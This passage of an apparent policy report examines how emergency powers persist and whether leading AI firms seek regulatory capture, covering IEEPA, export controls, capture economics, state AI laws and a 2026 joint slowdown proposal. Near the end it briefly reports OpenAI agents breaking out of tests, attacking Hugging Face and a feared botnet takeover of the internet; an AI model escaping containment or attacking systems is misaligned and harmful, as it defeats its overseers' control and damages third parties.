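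Most of the other long emergencies also concern foreign disputes. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations under the National Emergencies Act, Part 1* (2019) lists the emergencies in force that February, and nearly all support sanctions, such as those against people involved in the wars in Yemen and South Sudan. Some emergencies over foreign disputes do end when relations change. The Brennan Center's list shows that the Panama emergency of 1988 ended in April 1990, a few months after American forces removed Manuel Noriega from power.

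In May 2003, soon after the American invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to protect Iraq's development fund and other Iraqi property from legal claims. In July 2004 he revoked an earlier emergency, declared in 1990 against the government the invasion had overthrown. The 2003 emergency, which was meant to help that government's successor, was still in force twenty years later.

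In July 2023 the House finally voted on whether to end five of the old sanctions emergencies. These were the first resolutions that members had ever introduced against emergencies under IEEPA:

| Emergency | Year declared | Votes to end it | Votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 2003 | 26 | 394 |
| Syria | 2004 | 29 | 394 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 2006 | 27 | 381 |
| Libya | 2011 | 30 | 388 |
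| Yemen | 2012 | 27 | 393 |

The veto cannot explain these results, since the resolutions fell far short of even a simple majority. Congress has also often told presidents to impose sanctions under IEEPA, which suggests that most members approve of the arrangement. Their approval does not prove that every sanction was still useful, because each debate lasted half an hour and a representative who knew little about Libya could safely vote for the status quo.

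The emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is harder to classify. It gave the president powers over military staffing, such as the power to call up reservists and relax limits on the number of officers, and presidents were still renewing it seventeen years later. The threat of terrorism had continued, but the armed forces would find flexible staffing rules convenient in any case, and a renewal notice alone cannot show which reason mattered more.

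If a president justified emergency AI controls by citing rivalry with China, the emergency would resemble the long sanctions emergencies more than the forgotten one over the postal strike, because the rivalry has no obvious end and members of Congress might hesitate to vote for anything that looked like a concession.

### How the Covid emergency ended

Trump declared the Covid emergency on 13 March 2020, and Biden continued it. Among other things, it let the health secretary waive certain rules for federal health programmes. Republicans won the House in the 2022 elections, and in February 2023 it voted 229–197 to end the emergency. The Senate agreed 68–23 in March, and Biden signed the resolution on 10 April. It was the only one of the sixteen resolutions introduced up to February 2025 to become law.

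The emergency had lasted a little over three years. Congress probably could not have ended it over Biden's veto, because the resolution got 229 votes in the House, well below the 284 needed for two-thirds of those voting. But Biden had little reason to veto it, since he had already announced that the emergency would end in May and a veto would have kept it in force for only another month.

Congressional pressure may also have shortened the Katrina emergency. Representative George Miller introduced a resolution against it on 20 October 2005, and Bush revoked the emergency two weeks later, though the timing does not prove that Miller caused this. Both cases suggest that emergencies with visible effects at home are easier to end than those that impose sanctions on distant governments, at least when the president is not determined to keep them. An AI control that cut off a product used by millions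 of Americans would also attract attention.

### Export controls after their law expired

The United States once relied on emergency powers to run a permanent system of export controls. The Export Administration Act of 1979 governed exports of civilian goods and technology with military uses, but Congress repeatedly failed to renew it before it expired. Presidents responded by declaring emergencies in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001 and using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to keep the existing regulations in force. They argued that foreigners would have unrestricted access to American technology if the controls lapsed, and that this was itself an extraordinary threat.

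The emergency declared in August 2001 was the legal basis for most of the export control system for seventeen years. The original statute had expired, but exporters still had to follow much the same rules and apply to the same officials for licences. A sunset clause can therefore achieve less if the president can use another law in place of the one that lapses.

Congress had created export controls in ordinary legislation and repeatedly revived the old act after it lapsed, when it could have abandoned it, so presidents were not imposing the controls on an unwilling legislature. Legislators seem to have disagreed more about how to update the controls than about whether to have any. In 2018 they passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over most of the controls. The emergency still had some use after that, because, as Casey and Wilhelm note,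 IEEPA still supported some controls related to weapons of mass destruction in 2022.

A president using IEEPA has to renew the emergency every year, and Congress has at least a formal opportunity to end it. The 2018 Act gave the system a firmer legal basis but removed that deadline, because it lets the Commerce Department restrict exports without a declared emergency. The department used the Act against Anthropic in June 2026. Unless officials include an end date, a restriction under the Act can continue without the annual notice required by the National Emergencies Act, the main law on emergencies. That law could therefore fail to cover an AI control that people would ordinarily call an emergency measure.

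### The 2026 ruling on tariffs

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then put tariffs on imports from almost every country. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA did not authorize tariffs.

The question was whether the president's power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA included a power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that Congress names tariffs explicitly when it lets presidents set them. The government had argued that if IEEPA allowed the president to prohibit imports, it must also allow the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that a tariff differs in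 kind from a prohibition because it raises revenue.

The ruling limits what a president can do in an emergency but not how long the emergency can last. The justices did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were really emergencies, and the majority declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the tariffs remained in effect until the Supreme Court decided because the lower courts had paused their own rulings. The judgment came more than a year after the first tariffs were announced.

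The emergencies could also remain in force without the tariffs. Trump had declared one over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, an entry in the Leadership Now Project's tracker of political risks to business, reports that he dropped the tariffs after the ruling but kept the emergency. Nixon's trade emergency had also outlasted his import surcharge.

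Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined, so it is not binding. He applied the major questions doctrine, under which the government must point to clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of exceptional economic or political importance. He wrote that the doctrine covers emergency laws too, and that under the government's reading of IEEPA, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. Justice Elena Kagan and two other justices reached the same result without the doctrine. The three dissenters thought IEEPA clearly allowed tariffs.

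Gorsuch, writing separately, also warned that once courts have read a power into a statute, it "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve" because presidents will veto attempts to take it back (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The 2019 votes fit this argument well.

Dreeben and colleagues think he exaggerated. They point out that Congress recovered powers in 1976, and that in 2025 Trump signed a defence bill that repealed the 1991 and 2002 Iraq war authorisations. Congress can also attach conditions to spending bills that a president cannot realistically veto, as it did in 2011 when it restricted Barack Obama's ability to transfer detainees out of Guantanamo Bay. So Congress can take powers back, but sometimes very slowly. The 1991 authorisation lasted 34 years. A ban on spending money to enforce an AI control might work faster, if enough members cared about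 it to hold up the budget.

For AI developers, the binding part of the ruling is fairly narrow. It would make a special tax on foreign users of a model hard to defend under IEEPA. An order forbidding a company from supplying the model to foreigners would be closer to the prohibitions that the majority left intact, although the company could still argue that the order exceeded IEEPA on other grounds. An order to stop training a model inside the United States would be harder to fit within IEEPA, because the president would have to identify property in which a foreigner had an interest. The ruling did not concern the Export Control Reform Act, so it does not change the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

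## When an established firm gains from keeping a control

Some controls last because the law makes them hard to end. Others also have defenders, and economists have argued for half a century that these often include the regulated firms. Obeying a rule costs a firm money, but the firm can still gain if the rule costs its rivals more.

### Why firms ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries buy from politicians with votes and money. Only a government can lawfully force people to pay or to stop trading. An industry can ask it to use that power to provide cash, limit new firms, fix prices, or hold back competing products, as butter producers would like it to do with margarine.

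A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

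Some of his evidence came from the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks and every state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where rail journeys were longer and trucks threatened the railways less. They were also looser where the roads were better, but a legislature that cared only about road damage would have done the same.

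Stigler's test on occupational licensing was less convincing. He examined whether an occupation's size and its concentration in cities explained when states began to license it, using eleven occupations, from beauticians to veterinarians. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he admitted that the results were not robust.

Readers now treat Stigler's article as the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. His best-known claim was that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. That claim is too strong, because regulated firms plainly don't always get what they want.

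Sam Peltzman (1976) corrected this by giving consumers some influence. Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989) describes his version, in which politicians take part of the producers' profit and give it to groups of consumers whose votes justify it. American railways, for example, accepted a requirement to run passenger trains at a loss as long as they got other rules they wanted. Gary Becker then explained why protection has a limit. Each further price rise costs consumers more than it earns producers, so at some point the opposition outweighs the support. A government that shielded the leading AI firms might likewise expect them to serve schools or hospitals at low prices, and it could not let them charge whatever they liked.

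### Why the losers seldom organise

Consumers often lose votes to producers even though they usually outnumber them. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why. Suppose that a rule costs a billion customers $6 billion a year in total and brings three firms $1 billion each. A customer who fought the rule would bear the whole effort to save $6 a year, and would save the same amount if somebody else fought it. Each firm can pay for lobbyists out of its gain, and three firms can easily agree on how to split the cost. According to ProMarket (2021), a website on business and politics, Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that producers, as the more compact group, will organise better.

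Many customers will never learn of the loss. Finding out what a rule does takes time, and one vote is unlikely to change the outcome, so it makes sense for most people to stay ignorant.

Large buyers have more reason than small ones to resist protection that raises prices. Stigler noticed that licensed occupations were less likely than others to work for businesses. States with more livestock per rural resident were also slower to license vets, probably because farmers could see what licensing would cost them. A bank or software company that spends millions of dollars a year on AI models is in a similar position, so protection for AI firms may meet more resistance than Olson's argument alone would suggest.

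### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can hurt a competitor by selling below cost until the competitor gives up, but it loses money in the meantime. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper method, making the competitor's business more expensive to run. The firm can then raise its price or market share immediately, even if the rival survives. A compulsory product standard could shut out rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

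Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the market price as given. When a rule raises the rivals' costs, they supply less at any price, so the dominant firm can charge more without selling less. It gains if this price rise is larger than the increase in its own average cost:

ΔMC ÷ [1 + d / ((1 − s) × f)] > ΔAC

ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of supplying one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. s is the dominant firm's market share, and d and f measure how strongly demand and the rivals' supply respond to price.

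For instance, a rule might add $10 to the rivals' cost and $3 to the dominant firm's, with s at 60% and f at 2. If d is 0.5, the price can rise by about $6.15 and the firm profits. If d is 4, because customers can easily switch, the price can rise by only $1.67 and the firm loses. A leading AI company therefore doesn't gain from a costly rule if its customers would hire people or buy ordinary software instead.

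Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the model to government rules. They found that blocking a newcomer is a "better buy" than hampering a firm already in the market. The established rival has spent money it cannot get back, so it will fight hard to keep earning. The newcomer can still invest elsewhere, so it will spend less on the fight.

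They also found that a rule can benefit a whole industry without keeping anyone out. If a rule makes many competing firms all produce less, the price may rise by more than their average costs do, as if they had formed a cartel. A slowdown that covered every AI lab might work this way, and it could also save the labs some of the expense of racing. These benefits would not make the danger the labs cite any less real.

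### Moral advocates and profiting firms

Politicians can rarely defend a rule by saying that it will enrich a few companies. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how they can justify such a rule on other grounds. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politics.

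The two groups did not need to like each other or even meet. In AI, people who fear that humans will lose control of advanced systems might supply the moral argument for a licence, and incumbents might supply the lobbyists. A single company can also supply both. Owen observed in *What Makes Reform Happen* that most people who take part in regulatory proceedings have money at stake and argue in terms of the public interest. A company's public-spirited argument is therefore very weak evidence of its motives.

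The details of the rule a firm supports may help show whether it wants safety or protection from competitors. A Baptist would have welcomed anything that reduced drinking, including a campaign to persuade people to stop, but a bootlegger needed a ban on legal sales while people kept drinking. Similarly, someone worried only about dangerous AI models should accept any test that catches them, whoever runs it and however little it costs, while an incumbent that wants protection will prefer a test that newcomers cannot afford.

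### An invented example with three incumbents

A hypothetical market shows when an incumbent would want to keep a control. Three AI developers each earn $4 billion a year. If a fourth enters, the added competition will leave all four earning $2.5 billion each.

At a discount rate of 10%, a steady $2.5 billion a year is worth 2.5 ÷ 0.10 = $25 billion today. Entering costs $18 billion, mostly for data centres and training. The fourth firm would gain a net $7 billion, so it enters.

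Suppose that after an emergency the government requires a licence, and that getting one costs a newcomer $8 billion in tests, security and delay. Entry then costs $26 billion for a business worth $25 billion, so the fourth firm stays out. The incumbents already have licences, but each pays $0.5 billion a year to comply. Each keeps $3.5 billion of its $4 billion annual profit, which is $1 billion more than it would earn without the control.

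The incumbents instead want the government to lift the control if it also delays their own products at a cost of $2 billion a year each. Each is then left with $1.5 billion, which is $1 billion less than it would earn with the fourth firm in the market. They also want the control lifted if newcomers are exempt, because they then pay to comply and still face the fourth firm.

| Situation | Earnings before the control's costs ($bn a year) | Cost of the control | What each incumbent keeps | Compared with no control |
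|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control; fourth firm enters | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Licence keeps the fourth firm out | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Licence also delays incumbents' products | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Newcomers are exempt; fourth firm enters | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Keeping the fourth firm out is worth 4 − 2.5 = $1.5 billion a year to each incumbent. An incumbent will support the control if the control costs it less than that and oppose it if it costs more. We would therefore expect incumbents to defend controls that bind entrants more than themselves, such as an operating licence that existing labs already hold. A cap on automated research that bound only a leading lab would be more like the case of delayed products.

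The licence protects the incumbents only if it changes the fourth firm's decision. At a discount rate of 15%, the business would be worth less than $17 billion and the firm would stay out even without the licence. At 9%, it would be worth nearly $28 billion and the firm would pay for the licence and enter. In both cases the incumbents get no protection for their $0.5 billion a year. Incumbents may therefore welcome the removal of a licence that looks like a large barrier to entry.

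The example also shows why it is cheaper to block a newcomer before it invests than to shut it down afterwards. Before it invests, the fourth firm can gain only $7 billion from entering, so it would spend at most that much to stop the licence. The licence is worth 1 ÷ 0.10 = $10 billion to each incumbent, so even one of them could outspend the newcomer. Once the fourth firm has spent an unrecoverable $18 billion, a rule that shut it down would cost it the full $25 billion. A single incumbent would not find that fight worthwhile, though all three together might. An emergency control is therefore likely to meet the least resistance if it comes before potential rivals have invested.

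The figures will differ among real incumbents. A lab with a new model ready for sale loses more from a delay than a lab that is a year behind, which may welcome a pause that its competitor opposes. Predictions that treat "the industry" as a single group can therefore be wrong.

### Why removing a control is harder than adopting one

In the argument so far, an incumbent that gains $10 billion when a control is adopted loses $10 billion when it is repealed, so nothing makes repeal harder than adoption. Gordon Tullock (1975) gave one reason it can be harder, which he called the transitional gains trap. People who own a protected business when the protection starts get a windfall. They sell to new owners at a price that includes the future benefits, so the new owners earn only an ordinary return but would still suffer large losses if the scheme ended.

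In the invented market, an incumbent that keeps $3.5 billion a year is worth $35 billion, while one that has to compete with the fourth firm is worth $25 billion. If the licence took investors by surprise, the original shareholders gained $10 billion. A pension fund that buys in later at the higher price earns 10% a year, the same as it could get elsewhere. If the government then abolishes the licence, the fund loses 29% of its investment, even though it never made an unusual profit.

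Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, applied the argument to New York, where drivers had put their savings into taxi licences. Kay thought such licensing systems could never be undone, but in the next decade ride-hailing apps wiped out much of the value of the licences by letting other cars compete, even though the city never abolished them. Foreign AI developers could likewise reduce the value of American AI licences if customers were free to use foreign models.

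Tullock argued in a later article, *Achieving Deregulation*, that reformers should often pay the losers to stop objecting. When nineteenth-century British reformers abolished government posts that required no work, they let the holders keep their salaries until they died, and so met little opposition. A government would find it much harder to justify paying $10 billion each to three of the richest companies in the world. Tullock also noted that most protected industries waste part of their profit. Airlines that could not compete on price, for example, spent money on better service. Firms that waste profit this way have less to lose from repeal, so the trap is weaker.

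Robert McCormick, William Shughart and Robert Tollison (1984) gave another reason, which concerns the people who would gain from repeal. When firms spend money to obtain protection, society loses the more useful work that the lawyers and lobbyists could have done. Abbott and Brady (1991), in *Welfare Gains from Innovation-Induced Rent Seeking*, summarise the argument that most of that money cannot be recovered, so deregulation may bring smaller returns than economists had assumed. If the three AI firms spent $20 billion to get their licence rule, blocking the rule at the start would have saved that money and prevented higher prices. Repeal can only bring the prices down, while each incumbent still has $10 billion to lose from it.

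Abbott and Brady answered that this undervalues repeal when a rule is blocking new products. Repeal can create new markets, and firms that hope to sell in them have a reason to pay for the campaign. Their example was American air pollution law, which restricted the trading of pollution permits between existing firms and new plants, and so encouraged firms to keep old, dirtier equipment running. In AI, well-funded start-ups and their investors could pay for a repeal campaign. The $7 billion that the invented fourth firm expects to gain from entry would justify a large lobbying budget, even if the incumbents have more to spend.

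The theory has to account for governments deregulating several industries in the 1970s and 1980s. Peltzman argued in 1989 that controls tend to end once producers stop profiting from them. Members of the New York Stock Exchange had fixed their commissions since the eighteenth century. By the 1970s, however, large investors were trading elsewhere, and brokers were spending the extra profit on free research to attract them. Congress ended fixed commissions in 1975. Limits on bank interest rates likewise began to hurt banks when savers moved their money to unregulated institutions.

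Other cases fit less well. Unionised truckers were still earning a large and growing premium when Congress removed the controls that protected them, and Peltzman himself thought the public-interest view better explained the end of the long-distance telephone monopoly. Brookings reports that Roger Noll and Michael Levine disputed even some of the cases he counted as successes. They argued that airlines, for example, were gaining more from regulation when it ended. Theories like Stigler's help identify who will lobby, but Crandall argued in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation* that they do not necessarily predict when or where deregulation will succeed.

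### What it takes to prove capture

An incumbent's gain from a control does not show that the incumbent caused it. Companies have often opposed new regulation. In the invented market, all three firms might have testified against the licence and still earned an extra $1 billion a year because of it.

A control is not necessarily harmful because an established firm gains from it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's later examples. Large drug companies can afford the tests required by the US Food and Drug Administration far more easily than small ones can, and the banking rules of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. Both sets of rules may still make the public safer on balance. Similarly, a licence that kept a careless fourth AI developer out of the market might be worth the higher prices, even if the other three developers profited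 from it.

Political pressure can also favour small firms. When the United States allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler considered this typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. An AI law that exempts small developers follows the same pattern, and it may impose compliance costs on the leading developers without protecting them from competitors.

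Salop and colleagues proposed a test to rule out some accusations. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and increase the accused firm's profits, the pursuit of profit does not explain it. Ruling out that motive would not prove that the rule serves the public, and a rule that does enrich someone may also correct a real problem. Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economic version of capture theory the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in the theory and the research behind it.

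Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a book they edited. Someone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could prove wrong, and then show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted. They also have to show that the industry intended the change and did something that plausibly caused it. A list of meetings with lobbyists would not be enough, because officials may listen and then do what they had already planned.

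A good case for capture of the invented licence might start with reviewers finding no dangerous faults for three years and officials drafting a cheaper test. If the officials withdrew the draft after the incumbents lobbied against it, without new safety evidence, the accusation would be fairly strong. If they withdrew it because a model had just failed the existing test, the accusation would be weak, even though the incumbents gained the same amount.

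A pattern of favourable treatment is not enough to show capture. Carpenter's earlier *Protection without Capture* (2004) models an agency that approves new products, learns about them as it goes and responds to public demand. In the model, older and larger firms can do better than newcomers without having captured the agency, partly because the agency may know more about a company it has dealt with before. Similarly, an AI licensing office that had tested five of a lab's models might approve the sixth faster than the first model from an unfamiliar lab.

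Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, the industry has made a rule worse, but the public still benefits from having it. Abolishing an AI control makes sense only when capture is strong. If incumbents had only pushed the price of a useful licence up to $8 billion, the government could lower the price and keep the tests.

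Capture can also shorten a control's life. Carpenter calls it corrosive capture when firms get regulators to weaken rules that the public needs. If the licence in the invented market delayed the incumbents' products while the danger was still real, each incumbent would gain $1 billion a year from its repeal. A government that gave in to them would be just as captured as one that kept a useless licence for their benefit.

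## What leading AI firms have asked for, and who would gain

Critics have accused the leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture for about as long as those companies have asked for regulation. The companies have supported some rules that would have protected them from competition, but they have also opposed rules that might have done the same. OpenAI has changed its position more than once.

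### The accusation since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and take licences away from developers that broke its safety standards. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and led the market, so it would probably have been among the first firms to get a licence.

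Altman said he did not want the rules to hold back small companies or open-source projects, and wrote that week that regulatory capture was bad. But in October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to capture the regulation of the industry. Meta was publishing the weights of its own models at the time, so it also had a commercial interest in the question.

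OpenAI later dropped the idea. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic risks from the most expensive models, which the governor vetoed. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make developers get government approval before releasing a model. By then several competitors had models close to OpenAI's, so a licensing requirement would no longer have kept them out and might have delayed OpenAI's own releases. A firm that cared only about profit would have changed its position at about that time. But Altman may simply have been adapting to the new Trump administration, which disliked AI regulation.

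In 2026 OpenAI asked for federal rules again. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) recounts that the company published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. According to notes collected in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters at the Capitol later that summer that he was open to mandatory testing before release, though the "right version matters a lot". He also called open source an important part of the ecosystem.

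Anthropic has supported regulation more steadily. In the best-known accusation against it, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, and that the Californian law it had supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in revenue.

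The point about customers is only partly convincing. Anthropic would lose money if regulation put start-ups that build apps on its models out of business, but start-ups that train their own models are its competitors. The revenue exemption is a better answer, because anyone can check it against the text of the law.

Other writers disagree about how likely capture is in this industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is unusually prone to it, because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials turn to these better-informed companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, although they have often used existing rules to their advantage. It treats other groups, such as teachers,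 doctors and lawyers, as the greater risk, because they might press a central AI regulator to protect their jobs, and AI developers could then become the victims of capture.

### What policy experts reported

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture would look like in American AI policy, which companies were influencing it, and how. The experts most often mentioned these channels:

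| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

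The experts worried mainly that companies would get weak regulation or none, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. This is closer to Carpenter's corrosive capture than to a licence that keeps newcomers out. If the companies' influence mostly had this effect, an emergency control would be more likely to be repealed too early than to last too long.

Interviews of this kind can show how a company might influence policy, but not how much it did. The counts record how many experts mentioned a channel, so an expert who had only read about academic capture would count the same as one who had watched it happen. Seventeen people cannot represent everyone who works on AI policy, and their impressions would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

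### Who the state laws cover

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before the governor signed it in September 2025, so the law is a good test of Sacks's accusation. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have the most duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. Developers with less revenue must still publish some information about new models and report serious safety incidents.

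New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The legislature's version covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments to use California's $500 million revenue threshold instead. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York also sets higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million compared with California's $1 million.

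A start-up would need roughly $140 million to reach even the computing threshold. This assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The cost falls as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will cover more developers over time unless legislators raise it. The revenue threshold will exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties for longer.

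Hard figures for the cost of compliance are scarce, so this rough estimate assumes that a company needs $5 million a year for staff, lawyers and outside experts. That is 1% of revenue for a firm that has just crossed the threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion, so the rule burdens the newcomer more. At a discount rate of 10%, however, $5 million a year has a present value of only $50 million. In the invented market with three incumbents, a licence had to cost the fourth firm more than $7 billion to keep it out. The state laws would have to cost over a hundred times this guess to have the same effect.

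A growing firm takes on all the duties at once when its revenue reaches $500 million. It might delay a contract to stay under that threshold for another year, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. But a firm with that much revenue has customers and investors, and a few million dollars in costs would not ruin it. Sacks's charge is therefore weak against California's law. It might be stronger against fifty different state laws, because the paperwork for each would add a fixed cost, and Anthropic has opposed attempts to stop states from writing their own.

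### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

The argument changed in September 2026, when the companies began to talk about slowing down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

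He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else, and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
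2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected some of this to need government support, because it raised legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side is complying.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes one ranking of possible international agreements by difficulty. In that ranking, a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to get. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit on systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

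Amodei mentioned that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He also wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant this only to reassure companies that feared losing ground if they behaved responsibly, but a firm in the lead would also want a strategy that preserved its advantage.

Altman agreed within about a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators and said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also agreed, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post that calls the whole proposal a moat. Then OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that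 the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Meta was the exception among the largest developers. Hoffman (2026) writes in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "certainly wants no part" of an arrangement like OPEC. Lehane named no smaller developer as a partner in the talks. Smaller firms could lose if the leaders wrote standards to suit themselves, but they could also use the time to catch up.

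### How a joint slowdown could protect the leaders, or cost them

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but did not think the industry should police itself. How much Anthropic would gain from its proposal depends mostly on who else has to slow down.

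Suppose a leading lab scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 80. Each gains 20 points a year, so the follower is a year behind. A limit then cuts the gain to 10 points a year for any lab it covers.

| Who slows down | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Time for the follower to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 140 | 120 | 1 year |
| Both | 120 | 100 | 2 years |
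| Only the leader | 120 | 120 | 1 year |

A limit on both labs doubles the leader's head start from one year to two, while a limit on the leader alone eliminates it in two years. Leaders who wanted protection would therefore ask for a limit on everyone, including firms far behind them.

Amodei's second step would apply only to frontier companies in democratic countries. Companies behind the frontier could move at full speed until they caught up, and Chinese labs would face no limit unless the third step succeeded. The leaders would therefore gain some protection from one another but very little from anyone else. This counts against the accusation of capture, although governments could easily extend the limit to more companies later, and the leaders would then have a reason to keep it.

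The leaders might also save some of the expense of racing one another. Customers would pay for this by waiting longer for better models.

The companies, however, have built data centres for a business that they expect to keep growing. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, a newspaper column (Doescher, 2026), argues that Anthropic must keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. This may be true, but a slowdown could itself hold the revenue back, because customers who see less difference between this year's expensive model and a cheap one from last year may switch to the cheap one. OpenAI also paused some of its own work in late September after agents again escaped from a secure test environment, as Fortune reported, though no agreement made its rivals share the burden.

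Agreements to hold back production are also hard to keep. Any member can gain by cheating while the others comply, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the same temptation in a pause among AI labs. The embedded evaluators could see whether a lab was cheating, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. But such inspectors would be just as useful to a cartel whose only purpose was profit. The cartel would also welcome a government order to hold back, since a firm that broke it would face legal penalties as well as its competitors' anger.

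### The antitrust waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could easily count as one. In Constantin's account, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could have certain conversations about safety. He thought government mediation would help, but that governments only needed to permit the talks. An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

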